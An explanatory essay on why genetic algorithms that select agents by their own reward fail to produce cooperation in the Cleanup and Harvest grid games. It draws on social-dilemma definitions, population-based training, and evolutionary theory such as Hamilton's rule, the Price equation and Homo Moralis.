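# Why genetic algorithms with selfish rewards fail to produce cooperation in sequential social dilemmas, and what changes the outcome

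## Cleanup, Harvest and the genetic algorithm

Cleanup and Harvest are grid games in which five artificial agents pick apples. The group does badly when every agent looks after only its own count. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained each agent on a reward for its own apples and used a genetic algorithm to copy the highest scorers. The group total settled at 0 per episode in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest, which is what agents get by picking as fast as they can.

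In Cleanup, none of the selfish agents clean the river that waters the orchard, so no apples grow. In Harvest, they all pick apples as fast as they can, and the apples stop growing back.

### Dilemmas that unfold over many steps

In a social dilemma, an individual's interests conflict with the group's. Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which someone has to give up some of their own reward to provide something everyone can use. Individuals are tempted to free-ride, taking the benefit and leaving the sacrifice to others. Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which the resource already exists and individuals are tempted to take so much that it runs down.

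In the textbook model, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoff in the three standard cases.

| Game | Both cooperate | I cooperate, other defects | I defect, other cooperates | Both defect | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | fear |

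Greed means that exploiting a cooperator yields more reward than cooperating with one. Fear means that defecting against a defector yields more reward than being exploited by one.

Overfishing a lake takes many decisions. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that cooperativeness belongs to policies rather than single actions. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent sees to what it does next, and an agent must learn one before it can cooperate or defect. They defined a sequential social dilemma as a game played over many steps, with a set of cooperating policies and a set of defecting ones whose long-run payoffs satisfy the same inequalities as the matrix games. Most behaviour is cooperative to a degree, so they had to choose where to divide the two sets. They measured a relevant behaviour, such as how often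 an agent fires a beam at its rival, and set thresholds.

Leibo and colleagues studied two games in which the payoff matrix leaves out how hard each strategy is to learn. In Gathering, two agents compete for apples and can temporarily remove each other from play with a beam. In Wolfpack, two agents hunt a prey and earn more if both are near it when it is caught. The average payoffs in both games often form a Prisoner's Dilemma, but giving the agents larger neural networks had opposite effects. Defection increased in Gathering because the extra capacity helped agents learn to aim at a moving rival, which is the hard skill in that game. It decreased in Wolfpack, where the hard skill is hunting together.

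Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to any number of players $N$. Write $R_c(\ell)$ for the average return of the cooperators in a group that contains $\ell$ of them, and $R_d(\ell)$ for the average return of the defectors in that group. The game is a sequential social dilemma if:

- mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection, $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$;
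- mutual cooperation pays more than being exploited, $R_c(N) > R_c(0)$;
- fear or greed holds, or both. Fear is $R_d(i) > R_c(i)$ for small enough $i$, and greed is the same inequality for large enough $i$.

Taken literally, $R_c(0)$ is undefined, because it is the average return of cooperators in a group that has none. Counting only the *other* players avoids this problem. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses $C(x)$ for what a player earns by cooperating when $x$ of its co-players cooperate, and $D(x)$ for what it earns by defecting when $x$ of them cooperate, so that $C(x) = R_c(x+1)$ and $D(x) = R_d(x)$. With five players, the conditions become $C(4) > D(0)$ and $C(4) > C(0)$, plus $D(x) > C(x)$ for small $x$, large $x$ or both. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), a study of Cleanup with human players,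 counts cooperators in the same way.

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots these two curves against $x$, the number of cooperating co-players. At each $x$, the higher curve shows which choice gives the individual the larger payoff. The difference between the right end of the cooperation curve, where everyone cooperates, and the left end of the defection curve, where everyone defects, shows what the group loses if everyone follows their individual incentive. For the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table, the cooperation curve runs from 0 to 3 and the defection curve from 1 to 4. Defection is higher at both points, so each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

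Researchers can draw the Schelling diagram of a matrix game from its rules, but for a grid game they first need agents that cooperate and agents that defect. Hughes and colleagues produced these agents by modifying the games. In Harvest, they forced some agents to cooperate by preventing them from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small bonus tied to the group's reward. The resulting diagrams showed that both games are social dilemmas.

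The diagrams for Cleanup all show greed, meaning that once enough others clean, a player gets more reward by staying in the orchard. The diagrams for Harvest disagree. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that a defecting policy always gets more reward there, however many others cooperate, and the *OpenSocialJax* variant gives the same result. But *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of fast reimplementations, found fear without greed, since a player whose co-players all cooperate does better by cooperating too. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that each diagram describes only the particular policies used to make it. A defector who strips every patch in reach also ruins its own later harvest, and how far it goes depends on how it was trained. So it is safe to call Harvest a sequential social dilemma,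 but less safe to say that defection dominates in it.

Hughes and colleagues also call both games *intertemporal*, meaning that over any short enough horizon the best policy is to defect. An agent that considers only the next few steps always does best by picking the nearest apple, but this harms everyone later.

### The rules of the two games

Five players share a map, 38 by 16 cells in Harvest and 25 by 18 in Cleanup, for an episode of 1,000 steps. Each sees a window of 15 by 15 cells around itself. Players move, turn and pick apples, and each apple gives a reward of 1. They can also fire a fining beam, which subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from that of the player it hits. In Hughes and colleagues' version, the user loses nothing for a miss. Each hit therefore lowers the group's total reward by 51, the value of 51 apples, so even a fine that changes a free-rider's behavior benefits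 the group only if it prevents a larger loss.

In Harvest, an empty cell regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples are within two cells of it, counting horizontal plus vertical distance. The probability per step is 0 with no apples in range, 0.005 with one, 0.02 with two, and 0.05 with three or more. A patch that loses its last apple therefore grows no more until the episode ends.

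Taking the last apple in a patch earns a player 1 but can prevent about 63 later apples from growing. In a plus-shaped patch of five cells, each cell is within range of all the others. If one apple is left with 700 steps to go and everyone leaves it, each of the four empty cells has a 0.005 chance per step of growing an apple, so a second appears after about 50 steps. A third follows about 17 steps later. The players can then keep three apples standing and pick every new one. The two empty cells each regrow with probability 0.05 per step, which yields an apple about every ten steps, or roughly 63 over the rest of the episode.

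Shared five ways, the living patch is worth nearly 13 apples to each player, so even a selfish player should leave the apple alone if the other four will too. If one of them will take it anyway, a player gets nothing by leaving it and 1 apple by taking it first. Discounting weakens the case for restraint further, because learning agents usually count later rewards for less. With the factor of 0.99 per step that Wang and colleagues used, an apple 70 steps away counts for about half, and each player's share of the recovering patch shrinks from nearly 13 apples to about 1.1. That is barely more than the one apple in front of the player, so even a small risk that somebody else will take it first makes taking it now the better choice.

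Selfish agents overharvest because they share the resource with other players. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues built the forerunner of Harvest in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). When they put a single agent on a small map, it learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably, because no one else could take what it left.

**Cleanup.** Here the apples grow in a field, and a separate body of water, which the papers call a river or an aquifer, controls how fast. A new piece of waste appears with probability 0.5 per step until waste covers 40% of the river. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, in a straight line down to zero at saturation. Each episode starts just past that point with no apples at all, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. (The supplement to the paper by Hughes and colleagues gives the growth probability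 as $0.125x$, with $x$ the saturation of the river, which would make apples thrive on filth. The main text has growth falling as waste rises, and that is the game as everyone describes it.)

Cleaning uses a second beam and earns no reward. To hold the river's waste steady below saturation, a group has to remove one piece every two steps on average throughout the episode. Meanwhile, the apples grow some distance away, where the players who stayed behind can collect them. A cooperator in Harvest only has to refrain from overharvesting, but in Cleanup it has to leave the apples, clean the river and come back. An agent that has never seen cleaning lead to a reward has little reason to learn it.

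The number of cleaners a group needs depends on the version of Cleanup. The groups that Hughes and colleagues trained to dislike inequality settled on two regular cleaners out of five, whereas apples in the seven-player *SocialJax* version need at least three cleaners. In the *OpenSocialJax* variant, a lone cleaner among defectors still earns more than it would if nobody cleaned, so players have greed, but not fear, as a reason to defect.

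Scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. In the version by Perolat and colleagues, the regrowth rate rises from 0.01 with one or two apples in range to 0.1 with more than four, and the beam removes its target for 25 steps with no reward penalty for either player. *SocialJax* uses rates of 0.001 for one apple, 0.005 for two and 0.025 for three or more, so its patches recover far more slowly than those of Hughes and colleagues.

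The games are still hard. In the *OpenSocialJax* experiments of October 2026, teams of five copies of a language model played versions with hidden rules over repeated trials. None of the eight models tested kept its orchard alive for a full 400-step trial, and in the cleaning game, fewer and fewer agents did the work in nearly every team.

### Measuring a group

A single learner's score shows whether training works, but with several learners, scores can be badly misleading. In Perolat and colleagues' experiments, the agents got steadily better at finding and collecting apples, and the harvest collapsed as a result. At the low point, the group gathered less than half of what it had gathered at the start, when the agents moved at random. The harvest later recovered, mainly because the agents had learned to knock each other out of play, so fewer of them were collecting apples at any one time.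 Because a rising total can hide this kind of conflict, Perolat and colleagues introduced a set of outcome measures, which Hughes and colleagues and Wang and colleagues adopted with small changes and which papers such as *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) still use.

*Collective return* is the total reward that all players receive from the game in an episode, counting apples minus fines and the cost of fining.

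*Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, the usual index of income inequality. If $R^i$ is the return of player $i$, then

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}.$$

The formula gives 1 when all returns are equal. If one of five players takes everything, it gives 0.2, which is the lowest possible value in these games as long as nobody's return is negative. When the whole group earns nothing, as in Cleanup without cleaners, the fraction is zero over zero and the measure is undefined.

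*Sustainability* is the average time step at which players collect reward. A group that picks at an even pace through a Harvest episode scores about 500, while one that strips the map in the first 200 steps scores about 100. Wang and colleagues do not report sustainability for Cleanup because they consider it meaningless there. Hughes and colleagues count the waste that players clear in that game.

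### Learning within a life, copying between lives

The agents in these studies learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. An agent observes its surroundings, and its policy network, a neural network, gives a probability for each possible action. The agent acts, and the game returns a reward. After a stretch of play, the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely and the others less likely. Over millions of steps, this produces purposeful behaviour. Each agent learns on its own and treats the other players as a changing part of its environment.

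The extrinsic reward is the reward an agent gets from the game itself. Researchers can add an intrinsic reward, which they design themselves or find with a search procedure, and the agent then learns from the sum of the two. For example, the intrinsic reward might fall when other players collect few apples.

A genetic algorithm improves a population of candidates without any such adjustment. It gives each candidate a score, called its fitness, then replaces those with low fitness with copies of those with high fitness, makes small random changes to the copies, and repeats. It copies all of a candidate's traits, whether or not they raised its score, because it has no step that identifies why the candidate did well.

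Population-based training, or PBT, combines the two. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, developed it to tune hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that ordinary training leaves fixed. It runs as a loop:

1. Every network in the population trains by gradient descent for a while, each with its own hyperparameters.
2. The system measures how well each one performs.
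3. A network that lags behind drops its weights and hyperparameters and takes over those of a better one.
4. The copy's hyperparameters get a random nudge, and training goes on from there.

When PBT copies a network in step 3, the copy starts with every skill the original had learned. Biologists would call this Lamarckian inheritance; in nature, offspring do not inherit what their parents learned.

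Jaderberg and colleagues valued PBT in large part because the measure in step 2 can differ from the objective in step 1. In their toy example, the true score is $1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$, which is highest when both parameters are zero, but gradient descent can only optimise $1.2 - (h_0\theta_0^2 + h_1\theta_1^2)$, where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are hyperparameters. If both parameters start at 0.9 and $h = (1, 0)$, training shrinks $\theta_0$ but never changes $\theta_1$, and the true score stalls at about 0.4. PBT measures the true score and lets the population copy and change $h$ during training, so selection can steer learning towards a goal that learning alone does not pursue.

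Agents change on two timescales. An agent learns from its reward during its lifetime, and between lifetimes the genetic algorithm selects which agents to copy. "Selfish" can describe either process. An agent's learning signal may contain only its own extrinsic reward, or it may include a concern for others. Separately, the genetic algorithm may select agents by their own return or by the return of the whole group. All four combinations are possible, and they may produce different results. For example, if agents learn from an intrinsic reward for feeding others but are copied according to how many apples they collect themselves, selection tends to remove that intrinsic reward if it reduces their own apple count. The PBT baseline of Wang and colleagues, which ended at 0 and 400, is selfish on both timescales.

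PBT was built for problems in which a network's score depends only on that network. A translation model's score, for example, doesn't change when another model in the population improves. In Cleanup, a player's score also depends on the other players in its group. A free-rider grouped with four cleaners outscores each of them by eating apples that their work produced. The genetic algorithm then overwrites a cleaner with a copy of the free-rider, so later groups have fewer cleaners to produce apples.

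## What theory predicts when individual payoff decides who reproduces

A free-rider outscores the cleaners in its own group but earns nothing in a group without cleaners. A genetic algorithm compares agents that played in many different groups, so the outcome for the population depends on the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors across all their groups. A much simpler game than Cleanup is enough to compare these averages.

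### Five players and a doubled pot

Five players start with one coin each. Each can keep the coin or put it in a common pot. An experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally among all five, including those who put nothing in. A contributed coin therefore pays 0.4 to every player, so if $x$ of the other four contribute, a player gets

$$C(x) = 0.4(x+1) \quad\text{by contributing,}\qquad D(x) = 0.4x + 1 \quad\text{by keeping the coin.}$$

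Each player earns 0.6 more by keeping the coin, whatever the others do. Yet all five get 2 each if everyone contributes and only 1 each if nobody does. This linear public goods game is a social dilemma with both fear and greed. On a Schelling diagram, the payoffs for contributing and keeping are parallel lines.

Suppose half of a large population contributes and groups form at random. Everyone then has two contributing co-players on average. Contributors earn 1.2 on average and free-riders earn 1.8. If each type leaves copies in proportion to its payoff, the share of contributors falls from 50% to 40% in the next generation, then to 30%, 20%, 12% and 6%. The average payoff is 1 plus the fraction who contribute, so it falls from 1.5 to about 1.06 over those five generations.

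Selection lowers the population's average payoff at every step, even though it always copies the better performers. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) explains that the usual theorem that selection raises average fitness does not apply here, because an individual's fitness depends on how many others cooperate. Bacteria face the same problem when they release molecules that their neighbours can use. According to *Microbial Primer*, cells that make none of these molecules should at first spread through a well-mixed culture, even if the species would do better in the long run without such cells.

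Free-riders spread when they earn more than contributors on average across the whole population, and beating the contributors in their own group does not guarantee that. If the experimenter multiplied the pot by six instead of two, each coin contributed would return 1.2 to its owner. Free-riders would still finish one coin ahead of the contributors in their own group, but contributors would average 0.2 coins more across the population, so they would spread. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the game, in which free-riding is the dominant choice only when the multiplier is smaller than the number of players, as it is with a doubled pot and five players.

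### Who meets whom

Random matching gives both types the same company. Now let contributors meet each other more often than chance would have it. The assortment $r$ is the probability that a contributor's co-player contributes, minus the probability that a free-rider's co-player does. One way to picture it is that each co-player is a copy of yourself with probability $r$, and otherwise a random member of the population. If a fraction $p$ of the population contributes, the average payoffs are

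$$\text{contributors: } 0.4 + 1.6\,[\,r + (1-r)p\,], \qquad \text{free-riders: } 1 + 1.6\,(1-r)p.$$

Subtracting one from the other cancels $p$ and leaves a contributor's advantage of $1.6r - 0.6$. Contributors spread if $r$ is above 3/8 and die out if it is below, however many there are at the start.

Two groups of five are enough to check the formula, with four contributors in one group and one in the other. The four contributors earn 1.6 each and the lone contributor earns 0.4, for an average of 1.36. The free-rider grouped with the four contributors earns 2.6 and the other four free-riders earn 1.4 each, for an average of 1.64. On average, 60% of a contributor's co-players contribute, compared with 40% of a free-rider's, and the difference gives an $r$ of 0.2. The table compares this with other ways of forming groups when half the population contributes.

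| How groups form | $r$ | Contributors earn | Free-riders earn | Contributors' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, from 50 agents | −1/49 | 1.18 | 1.82 | −0.63 |
| At random, from a very large population | 0 | 1.20 | 1.80 | −0.60 |
| Four contributors in one group, one in the other | 0.2 | 1.36 | 1.64 | −0.28 |
| Fully sorted | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 |

Wang and colleagues' population has 50 agents, and an agent cannot be its own co-player. If 25 of the 50 contribute, then 24 of a contributor's 49 potential co-players also contribute, compared with 25 of a free-rider's 49. Random matchmaking in a finite population is therefore slightly worse for cooperators than no assortment.

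Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, argue that the basic requirement for altruism to evolve is that helpers receive more help than non-helpers do, and that family ties are only one way to meet it. In their thought experiment, either of two bacterial genes, A and B, can switch on production of a useful enzyme, which lowers the cell's own fitness. An experimenter always pairs a cell carrying A with a cell carrying B, and pairs cells that have neither gene with each other. Both genes spread because cells that help also receive help, even though carriers of A never help one another.

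Conversely, kinship does not help cleaners when matchmaking is random, even though a genetic algorithm fills its population with clones. When the algorithm overwrites a poor performer with a copy of a cleaner, the two agents are more closely related than siblings, but the copy is no more likely than a free-rider to be matched with the original.

### Hamilton's rule and the Price equation

Biologists usually state the threshold as Hamilton's rule, which William Hamilton published in 1964. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* states that a gene for cooperation spreads if the cost to the cooperator ($c$) is less than the benefit to the recipient ($b$) times the relatedness between them ($r$), or $c < br$. A helper's relatives probably carry the same gene, so helping them helps copies of the gene. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins.

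In the coin game, a contributor gives up 1 and gets 0.4 back, so the net cost is 0.6. The other four players receive 1.6 between them. Hamilton's rule becomes $0.6 < 1.6r$, which is the threshold of 3/8 again. (Fletcher and Doebeli also write a version that counts the contributor among its own beneficiaries. Their $r$ then has to exceed 1/2 in this game, but the condition is the same.)

Multi-level selection theory describes the same process as a contest between two forces. Within any mixed group, free-riders do better. But groups with more contributors do better than groups with fewer. The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, adds the two up. For groups of equal size,

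$$\bar{w}\,\Delta p = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(W_g,\, p_g)}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_g(w_i,\, x_i)\big]}_{\text{within groups}}$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the change in the fraction of contributors from one generation to the next, and $\bar{w}$ is the average payoff in the population. For group $g$, $W_g$ is the average payoff and $p_g$ is the fraction of members who contribute. For individual $i$, $w_i$ is the payoff, and $x_i$ is 1 if the individual contributes and 0 if not.

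With four contributors in one group and one in the other, the groups' average payoffs are 1.8 and 1.2. The between-group term is +0.09 because the group with more contributors earns more. The within-group term is −0.16 because free-riders in both groups earn one coin more than contributors. The sum is −0.07. Dividing it by the overall average payoff of 1.5 shows that the share of contributors falls from 50% to about 45%. If the groups are fully sorted, there is no variation within them, so the within-group term is zero. The between-group term is +0.25, and the share of contributors rises to 67%.

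The two accounts must agree here because assortment and variation between groups measure the same thing. If contributors tend to meet contributors, some groups have many of them and others have few. In the coin game, cooperation grows when more than half of the total variation in contributing is between groups rather than within them. That share is $(1+4r)/5$, which exceeds one half exactly when $r$ exceeds 3/8. In random groups of five, the share is only one fifth, all of it due to chance.

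The payoffs are also linear. Each extra contributor adds the same 0.4, so only the average number of contributing co-players matters. If a third contributor were worth more than a second, two populations with the same $r$ could behave differently, and predicting the outcome would require knowing how often each mix of players occurs. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) finds that the condition for altruism to invade is the same as Hamilton's rule when fitness is linear, and treats the non-linear conditions as generalisations of it.

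Both accounts assume that winners can replace losers anywhere in the population. If copying happened only inside each group, contributors would decline in every mixed group, and there would be no between-group term to offset the decline. Biologists call this the cancellation effect, where assortment does not help cooperators if they also compete mainly against each other. Wang and colleagues' algorithm copies agents within one population of 50, regardless of which agents played together, so assortment should have its full effect there.

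### Which preferences survive

The players in the coin game have fixed behaviour, but an agent in Cleanup learns whatever behaviour its reward favours, so it has something more like preferences. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) models evolution acting on preferences instead of actions. Individuals meet in pairs and play a game, each choosing the strategy that best serves its own preferences, which the other cannot see. Reproduction depends only on the material payoff $\pi$.

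The preferences that survive are a mixture of selfishness and a kind of morality. An individual with degree of morality $\kappa$ chooses its strategy $x$ against a partner's strategy $y$ to maximise

$$u_\kappa(x,y) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x).$$

The first term is the payoff the individual gets. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way, which is roughly Kant's test of acting as you would want everyone to act. Alger and Weibull's main theorem is that, under some technical conditions, the evolutionarily stable degree of morality equals the index of assortativity $\sigma$. This index is the limit of the assortment $r$ as one of the two types becomes very rare.

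When everyone in a population plays $x$ except for a few rare newcomers that play $y$, a newcomer meets another newcomer with probability $\sigma$ and a resident otherwise. Its average payoff is therefore $(1-\sigma)\pi(y,x) + \sigma\pi(y,y)$. Residents with $\kappa = \sigma$ already play the strategy that maximises this payoff, so no newcomer can do better by playing something else.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Individuals with $\kappa = \sigma$ therefore defect if $\sigma$ is below 1/3 and cooperate if it is above, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Siblings ($\sigma = 1/2$) should cooperate, and cousins ($\sigma = 1/8$) should not. At $\sigma = 0$, which corresponds to random matching, the moral term drops out and selfishness is stable. So if each agent in a randomly matched population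 has its own evolving reward function, and its own return decides whether it is copied, the theory predicts that the reward functions will become selfish.

The assumption that preferences are private matters because, if players can see what their opponents want, unselfish preferences may raise a player's own payoff even under random matching. A visible commitment changes how others respond. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the reward networks receive the other players' rewards as input but not those players' reward networks. Preferences are private in that sense, although 1,000 steps of play may well reveal them.

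Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) found in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists* that the theorem is false as stated. In their counterexample, moral residents earn 3.75, while a mutant that flips a coin between slightly too little effort and slightly too much earns about 3.751. They call this a relatively minor failure and repair it by restricting which mutants are allowed.

Their more serious objection concerns games in which the players should do different things. In one example, two players choose how hard to work. Each pays the square of its own effort, and both receive four times the larger effort, so the smaller effort is wasted. A random signal tells one player to work hard and the other to hold back, and $\sigma$ is 1/2. A moral player told to hold back still puts in an effort of 1, because it gives weight to the case in which its partner does no more than it does. Two moral players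 choose efforts of 1 and 2 and earn an average of 5.5. An ordinary altruist, who values the other's payoff at half its own, earns 6.5 as a rare newcomer and takes over. Once altruists are established, they choose efforts of 0 and 3 and earn an average of 7.5, while a moral newcomer earns only 6.5.

Cleanup is a game of this kind. A group needs a few cleaners and a few pickers, so five players who all did what they would want everyone to do would waste much of their time at the river. If either type of preference evolves there, Akdeniz and colleagues' altruist seems more likely to be the one. But the dispute makes no difference under random matching, where assortment is zero. The altruist they find stable also gives others a weight equal to the assortment, so in that case it is just as selfish as the other type.

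Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that the model explains human morality. People extend moral concern to strangers, with whom assortment is about zero, and they are unusually good at inferring what others want, which is hard to reconcile with private preferences. These objections weaken the model as an account of how human morality evolved, but not its prediction for a population in which the experimenter sets the matching.

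### Where the prediction can fail

Nowak lists five mechanisms that can allow cooperation to evolve, each under a simple condition. The last column of the table shows these conditions for the Prisoner's Dilemma above, in which helping lowers the helper's payoff by $c = 1$ and raises the recipient's by $b = 3$.

| Mechanism | How it works | Cooperation can evolve if | With $b = 3$, $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
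| Kin selection | helper and recipient have relatedness $r$ | $r > c/b$ | relatedness above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | the same two meet again with probability $w$ | $w > c/b$ | more than 1.5 meetings on average |
| Indirect reciprocity | a player knows another's reputation with probability $q$ | $q > c/b$ | reputations known over a third of the time |
| Network reciprocity | each player deals only with its $k$ neighbours | $b/c > k$ | fewer than 3 neighbours |
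| Group selection | $m$ groups of at most $n$ members grow and split | $b/c > 1 + n/m$ | $n$ less than twice $m$ |

Drawing players uniformly from 50 agents rules out networks and lasting groups, but reciprocity is still possible because the same five players stay together for 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues write that evolutionary theory predicts no altruism when individual reward weights evolve in a population that mixes at random, and they cite a 1981 paper by Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton. That paper is famous for tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. It can sustain cooperation between two players who keep meeting. Fletcher and Doebeli point out that tit-for-tat produces assortment by itself, because those who cooperate receive more cooperation even when partners are random. The prediction of failure is therefore safe only for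 agents that do not respond to what the others do during an episode.

Reciprocity is harder to get started among five players than between two. Suppose the coin game runs for $T$ rounds and some players contribute in the first round, then continue only as long as all five do. Compared with a free-rider in the same seat, such a player loses 0.6 in the first round. It gains 1 in every later round if all four co-players are of its own kind, which under random matching has probability $p^4$, so its expected advantage is $p^4(T-1) - 0.6$. These players therefore spread only if they already make up about half of the population with 11 rounds, or about 28% with 101 rounds. Copying by payoff keeps them common once they are common, but does not spread them when they are rare.

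The fining beam lets players punish a free-rider while still cooperating with everyone else. But fining is itself a public good, because the player who fines gives up reward and the whole group benefits if the free-rider reforms. For a similar reason, Nowak does not count punishment as a sixth mechanism for the evolution of cooperation: the evolutionary models in which it works all rely on reputation, groups or networks.

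These results also assume that strategies spread by copying, but agents in population-based training learn as well, which can lead to different outcomes. In work that Zheng and colleagues review, two agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma learned to cooperate when they gave enough weight to both past experience and future reward. When they discarded experience quickly or cared little about the future, they usually ended up defecting. So selfish learning can produce cooperation in a game this small, but whether it can do so among five agents on a grid is an empirical question.

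Chance matters more in small populations. In a population of 50, a mutation with no effect on fitness has a 1 in 50 chance of eventually taking over. According to Nowak, weak selection improves on those odds only if the newcomer is the fitter type when it makes up one third of the population. In the coin game, contributors earn 0.6 less than non-contributors at every frequency, so they fail this test too. They could still reach a majority by chance, but selection would work against them throughout.

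Spatial structure and non-linear payoffs are more serious exceptions. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2013), in *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, argue that biologists underestimated altruism because they concentrated on pairs and on linear public goods games. In their model, individuals live in groups and some migrate at random. Altruists who help only under certain conditions can spread even when they start out rare, at realistic group sizes and migration rates. This still depends on assortment, which arises because offspring tend to stay where they were born. Doncaster, Jackson and Watson (2013), in *Competitive environments sustain costly altruism with negligible assortment of interactions*, argue that altruism can evolve with almost no assortment where defectors mainly hurt each other. The coin game cannot show this effect because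 free-riders there do not harm each other, whereas in Harvest they strip the patches they all live on.

A non-linear payoff can also keep some cooperators in the population without any assortment. Suppose that cleaning costs 1 and that everyone in a group of five gets 3 if at least two players clean, and nothing otherwise. A player gains from cleaning only when exactly one of the other four cleans, since only then does its work make the difference. With random matching, a cleaner's average advantage is

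$$12\,p\,(1-p)^3 - 1,$$

which is positive when $p$ is between about 0.12 and 0.41. If fewer than 12% of the population clean, copying by payoff removes them all. If more do, the population settles at about 41% cleaners, or two in a group of five. Selfish selection can maintain cleaning in this game, but it cannot start it.

Cleanup may have this kind of threshold. If apples grow only when several agents clean, a lone cleaner gains nothing, and the population can stay at zero cleaners even though a mixture of cleaners and pickers would be stable. In the *OpenSocialJax* variant, a lone cleaner does better than it would if nobody cleaned, so cleaners should be able to spread when they are rare, and theory would predict a mixture instead of collapse.

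This makes cleaning hard to discover, and the difficulty has little to do with selfishness. Untrained agents fire the cleaning beam more or less at random, and a few lucky shots may not clear enough waste for an apple to grow. If one does grow, another player may eat it. An agent rewarded for the whole group's apples would have much the same trouble learning to clean, although it would be rewarded when another player ate them.

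The incentive to free-ride affects even an agent that knows exactly what cleaning does. A final score of 0 in Cleanup could result from this incentive or from agents never discovering how to clean. Starting the population with trained cleaners could separate the two causes. If they gave up cleaning or lost out to free-riders, the incentive would explain the score. If they persisted, the original agents had never discovered how to clean.

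## The population experiment with selfish fitness

Wang and colleagues compared populations that differed in how agents were grouped for an episode and in what kind of reward network, if any, the agents used. A reward network is a small neural network that takes in the rewards of all five players and computes an extra, intrinsic reward for the agent using it. In some populations, agents had no reward network and learned only from their own apples and fines. In others, each agent had its own reward network, which evolved along with the rest of the agent. In a third set, all five players in an episode shared one reward network, drawn from a separate population.

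Matchmaking was either random or assortative. In assortative matchmaking, the system ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank.

| Reward network | Random matchmaking | Assortative matchmaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | tested (the PBT baseline) | tested |
| Individual | tested | tested |
| Shared | tested | not tested |

Wang and colleagues left out the last combination because they considered assortative matchmaking and shared reward networks theoretically separate approaches. In every population, the genetic algorithm copied policies according to each agent's own return. Evolutionary theory predicts that selfish agents will outcompete cooperative ones under this rule when matchmaking is random and agents have either individual reward networks or none.

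### How the population trained

The population had 50 agents. Training repeated the following steps:

1. The system draws five agents and puts them in an arena, which is one running copy of the game. It keeps 500 arenas going in parallel, so each agent is playing in about 50 of them at any moment.
2. The five agents play for 1,000 steps, and the arena sends a recording of what each one saw, did and earned to that agent's learning process. The system then draws new players.
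3. The learning process adjusts the agent's policy network by gradient descent, using batches of 32 recordings of up to 100 steps each.
4. The agent's return from the episode goes into a running average, which is its fitness.
5. Once an agent has passed a burn-in period of 4 million steps, the genetic algorithm can update it on the basis of fitness. A copy inherits the trained policy network along with the settings that evolve: the learning rate, the weight on exploration and, where there is one, the individual reward network.
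6. The evolving settings mutate at a rate of 0.1. A mutation raises or lowers the learning rate or exploration weight by 20%, and adds or subtracts 0.1 from a weight in the reward network.

Because so many arenas run at once, some recordings come from a slightly older version of the policy than the one being trained. Wang and colleagues corrected for this with V-Trace, which weights each recorded action according to how likely the current policy is to choose it.

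The policy network included a memory module that received the agent's last action and last rewards. An agent could therefore respond to what happened earlier in an episode, which made reciprocity possible. But agents could not recognise each other from one episode to the next, so a cleaner could not build up a reputation. Wang and colleagues list the ability to recognise other agents across episodes as something to add in future work.

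They do not state which agents copy which. Jaderberg and colleagues tried several rules in the original PBT paper. In one, an agent in the bottom 20% copies a random agent from the top 20%. In another, an agent copies a randomly chosen agent if that agent's score is higher. The choice affects how fast a successful type spreads, but all these rules favour agents with higher fitness, which here is the agent's own return.

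### What the fitness score measures

After episode $n$, agent $i$'s fitness is

$$F_i^n = 0.999\,F_i^{n-1} + 0.001\,R_i^n,$$

where $R_i^n$ is its extrinsic return in that episode. Each new episode counts for only a thousandth of the score, which gives the average a memory of about 1,000 episodes. The burn-in lasts 4,000 episodes. Even if a copy starts with its parent's score, less than 2% of that score remains by the time the copy can be replaced.

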